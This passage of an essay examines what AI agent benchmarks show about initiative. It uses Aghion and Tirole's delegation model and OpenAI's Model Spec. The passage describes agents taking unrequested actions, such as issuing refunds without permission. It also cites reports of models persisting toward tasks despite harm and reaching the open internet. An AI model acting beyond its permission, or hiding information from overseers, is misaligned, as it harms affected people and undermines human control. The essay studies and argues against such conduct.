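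The available evidence also goes against Witkin's view that METR's trend is too steep. Witkin quotes METR's finding that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Because this overhead is fixed, it inflates the times for short tasks proportionally more than those for long ones. Similarly, in the two repairs to METR's code described earlier, the contractor took 16 times as long as the maintainer on the job that took the maintainer 5 minutes, but less than six times as long on the one that took 20 minutes. If the times for short tasks are inflated more, the true trend is steeper than METR's, though a handful of tasks can't settle this.

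In the comments on the Transformer article, a reader argued that METR's results in other fields show that the trend generalises. Witkin answered that those results share METR's faults. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. Witkin concluded that the chart should not change anyone's mind, except perhaps someone who doubted that AI was improving at software at all.

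Witkin is right that several tests with the same fault don't confirm one another. All of these tests have clear goals, so their agreement is very weak evidence about work without clear goals. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong for the work the tests cover. Memorised answers can't easily explain how agents have since written a working C compiler or completed 41% of a private set of freelance projects. The evidence therefore supports the general-ability argument well for planning and for follow-through before the handover, but much less for choosing what to work on.

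### Unrequested action is often unwanted

The last argument is that employers don't want much of this initiative. A client who orders a logo doesn't want a new company name too. An agent that finds the double charges and immediately refunds every customer could leave the firm short of cash or refund people who were charged correctly. So it could be better to leave initiative out of the benchmarks, because AI companies might train their models to take more unrequested action if it raised their scores.

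Aghion and Tirole model the trade-off a boss faces in deciding how closely to control an employee. The two can carry out one of several projects, and at first neither knows which are any good. The boss's favourite project would bring the firm a profit of B, and the employee's favourite would bring the employee a private benefit of b, such as more interesting work or a better career. If they carry out the employee's favourite, the firm can expect αB, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well that project serves the firm. If they carry out the boss's favourite, the employee can expect γb. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the employee with probability e. Finding out takes effort, and e is the model's measure of initiative.

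If the boss keeps the final decision, an informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed employee proposes. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect a profit of

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If she delegates the decision, an informed employee picks his own favourite, and she gets her way only when he knows nothing and she does:

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Delegation makes the employee try harder. If the boss can overrule him, being informed helps him only when she is uninformed, so he gains (1 − E)b from it. If she can't overrule him, he gains (1 − γE)b, which is more as long as γ is below 1.

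For example, suppose B is 100, E and γ are both 0.5, and the employee's disutility of effort is be²/2. His best choice of e is then 0.5 when the boss keeps the decision and 0.75 when she delegates it. In the full model the boss also investigates less after delegating, but this example keeps E fixed.

| | Boss keeps the decision | Employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the employee is informed | 50% | 75% |
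| Firm's profit if their aims are close (α = 0.9) | 72.5 | 80 |
| Firm's profit if their aims differ (α = 0.5) | 62.5 | 50 |

The firm gains from delegating when α is above 0.75 and loses when it is below. So the argument that unrequested action is unwanted holds when the worker's aims differ from the employer's or the worker often misunderstands what the employer wants. With a trusted worker, the firm can end up worse off by insisting on control.

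The model assumes that employees lose interest in looking for projects if somebody may overrule them. An AI agent may not react in this way. If e is the same whoever decides, subtracting the second formula from the first gives the benefit of keeping the decision:

EeB(1 − α).

This can't be negative, so a boss whose AI searches equally hard whether or not it can be overruled has no reason to give up the right to overrule it, except to save the time spent deciding. This result isn't in the paper but follows directly from its formulas. An employer can therefore have an AI's initiative without its unrequested actions. The AI can look for problems without restriction and bring proposals to someone who decides. An agent that reports the double charges shows as much initiative in finding them as one that issues the refunds, and it does much less damage if it is wrong.

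Rantakari (2010), in *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control*, recommends a similar arrangement even for people. In the paper's model, a manager who wants as much initiative as possible should always keep the authority to choose which ideas to implement but limit her own part in coming up with them.

The time it takes to decide remains a serious problem. A boss who gets ten times as many proposals can't investigate each one as carefully, so E falls and she approves more of the bad ones. Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can still stop the project later at some cost, so she intervenes only when the loss is large. This works better for actions that are easy to undo, such as correcting a draft, than for refunds or emails to customers. It also depends on the boss hearing about problems. In the model, a subordinate whose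 aims differ from the boss's may be better off keeping information from her, because an informed boss is more likely to overrule him.

#### What OpenAI asks of its models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks for good judgement where instructions don't cover a case, within the limits of human intent and oversight. In a passage of the Spec that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own.

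OpenAI wants a model to notice a lot, say what it has noticed and leave the decision to the user. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai from any restaurant nearby, and an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy before ordering and ask whether to add a note. Thezvi agrees with the principle but considers the example badly chosen, since someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order pad thai. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another example, in which the model helps a user compare job offers. The model may assume that the user still wants predictable hours, as the user said earlier, but it has to make that assumption clear so that the user can correct it.

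In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) already wanted its assistant to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions where appropriate. The new version has a section on supporting human oversight and correction, and it bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. Models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. But users can now override the general rule about limiting side effects, which thezvi regrets.

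CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully meet these aims. Persistence is also no substitute for good initiative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the company's models tended to keep trying to solve tasks "even when this could lead to harm", according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*.

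The fourth argument is therefore a good reason not to reward every unrequested action, but it doesn't justify leaving initiative untested. An employer who fears unwanted action needs to know how often an AI takes it, and the three benchmarks hardly measure this either. An agent can't ask questions in the Remote Labor Index, and an agent working on a GDPval task has no customers to refund. A useful test would give the agent the ability to issue the refunds and then record whether it missed the double charges, reported them or issued refunds without permission.

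### What a high score implies

A high score supports some conclusions much better than others.

A high benchmark score is good evidence that an AI can do similar tasks when given a complete brief. The value of that evidence depends on how serious a mistake would be. An 85% success rate is excellent for first drafts that somebody will read anyway, but far too low for payroll.

Success on separate tasks is weaker evidence of success on a whole project. If an AI gets each step of a five-step project right 85% of the time, it will get all five right only 44% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Good agents catch some of their errors, so measuring whole projects, as the Remote Labor Index does, is better than multiplying. A high score on that index is good evidence that an AI can do projects that one worker can complete from a written brief. It is much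 weaker evidence for a project like the hospital booking system, where the client's comments and a changing budget are part of the work. For the same reason, we couldn't tell from a three-year time horizon alone whether an AI would still need a manager.

A high score can mislead in either direction about whether an AI can do a job. METR says even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Lee adds that goals may change during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Lee expects the gap between the abilities we can measure and the ones we care about to grow, partly because it is hard to judge human workers in such situations too.

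An AI that scores highly can still have large effects on employment even if it never chooses a task. Suppose five analysts each spend a fifth of their time choosing, specifying and checking work, and AI takes over everything else. The remaining work would keep one person busy, so the firm could produce the same reports with one analyst, or up to five times as many with all five. The firm's choice would depend on how many reports it could use and whether one analyst could hold all the context that five used to have.

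A high score provides almost no evidence about whether an AI tends to pursue goals of its own. Excel has no goals, but it would get a very long time horizon on the right tasks. OpenAI doesn't want its models to autonomously pursue even the company's own broad goal of benefiting humanity (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Tests that supply every goal can't show whether models behave as OpenAI intends.

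An AI's lack of initiative should not reassure anyone very much. If it can carry out long projects from a brief, it can do so for anyone, including someone who wants to break into a company's computers.
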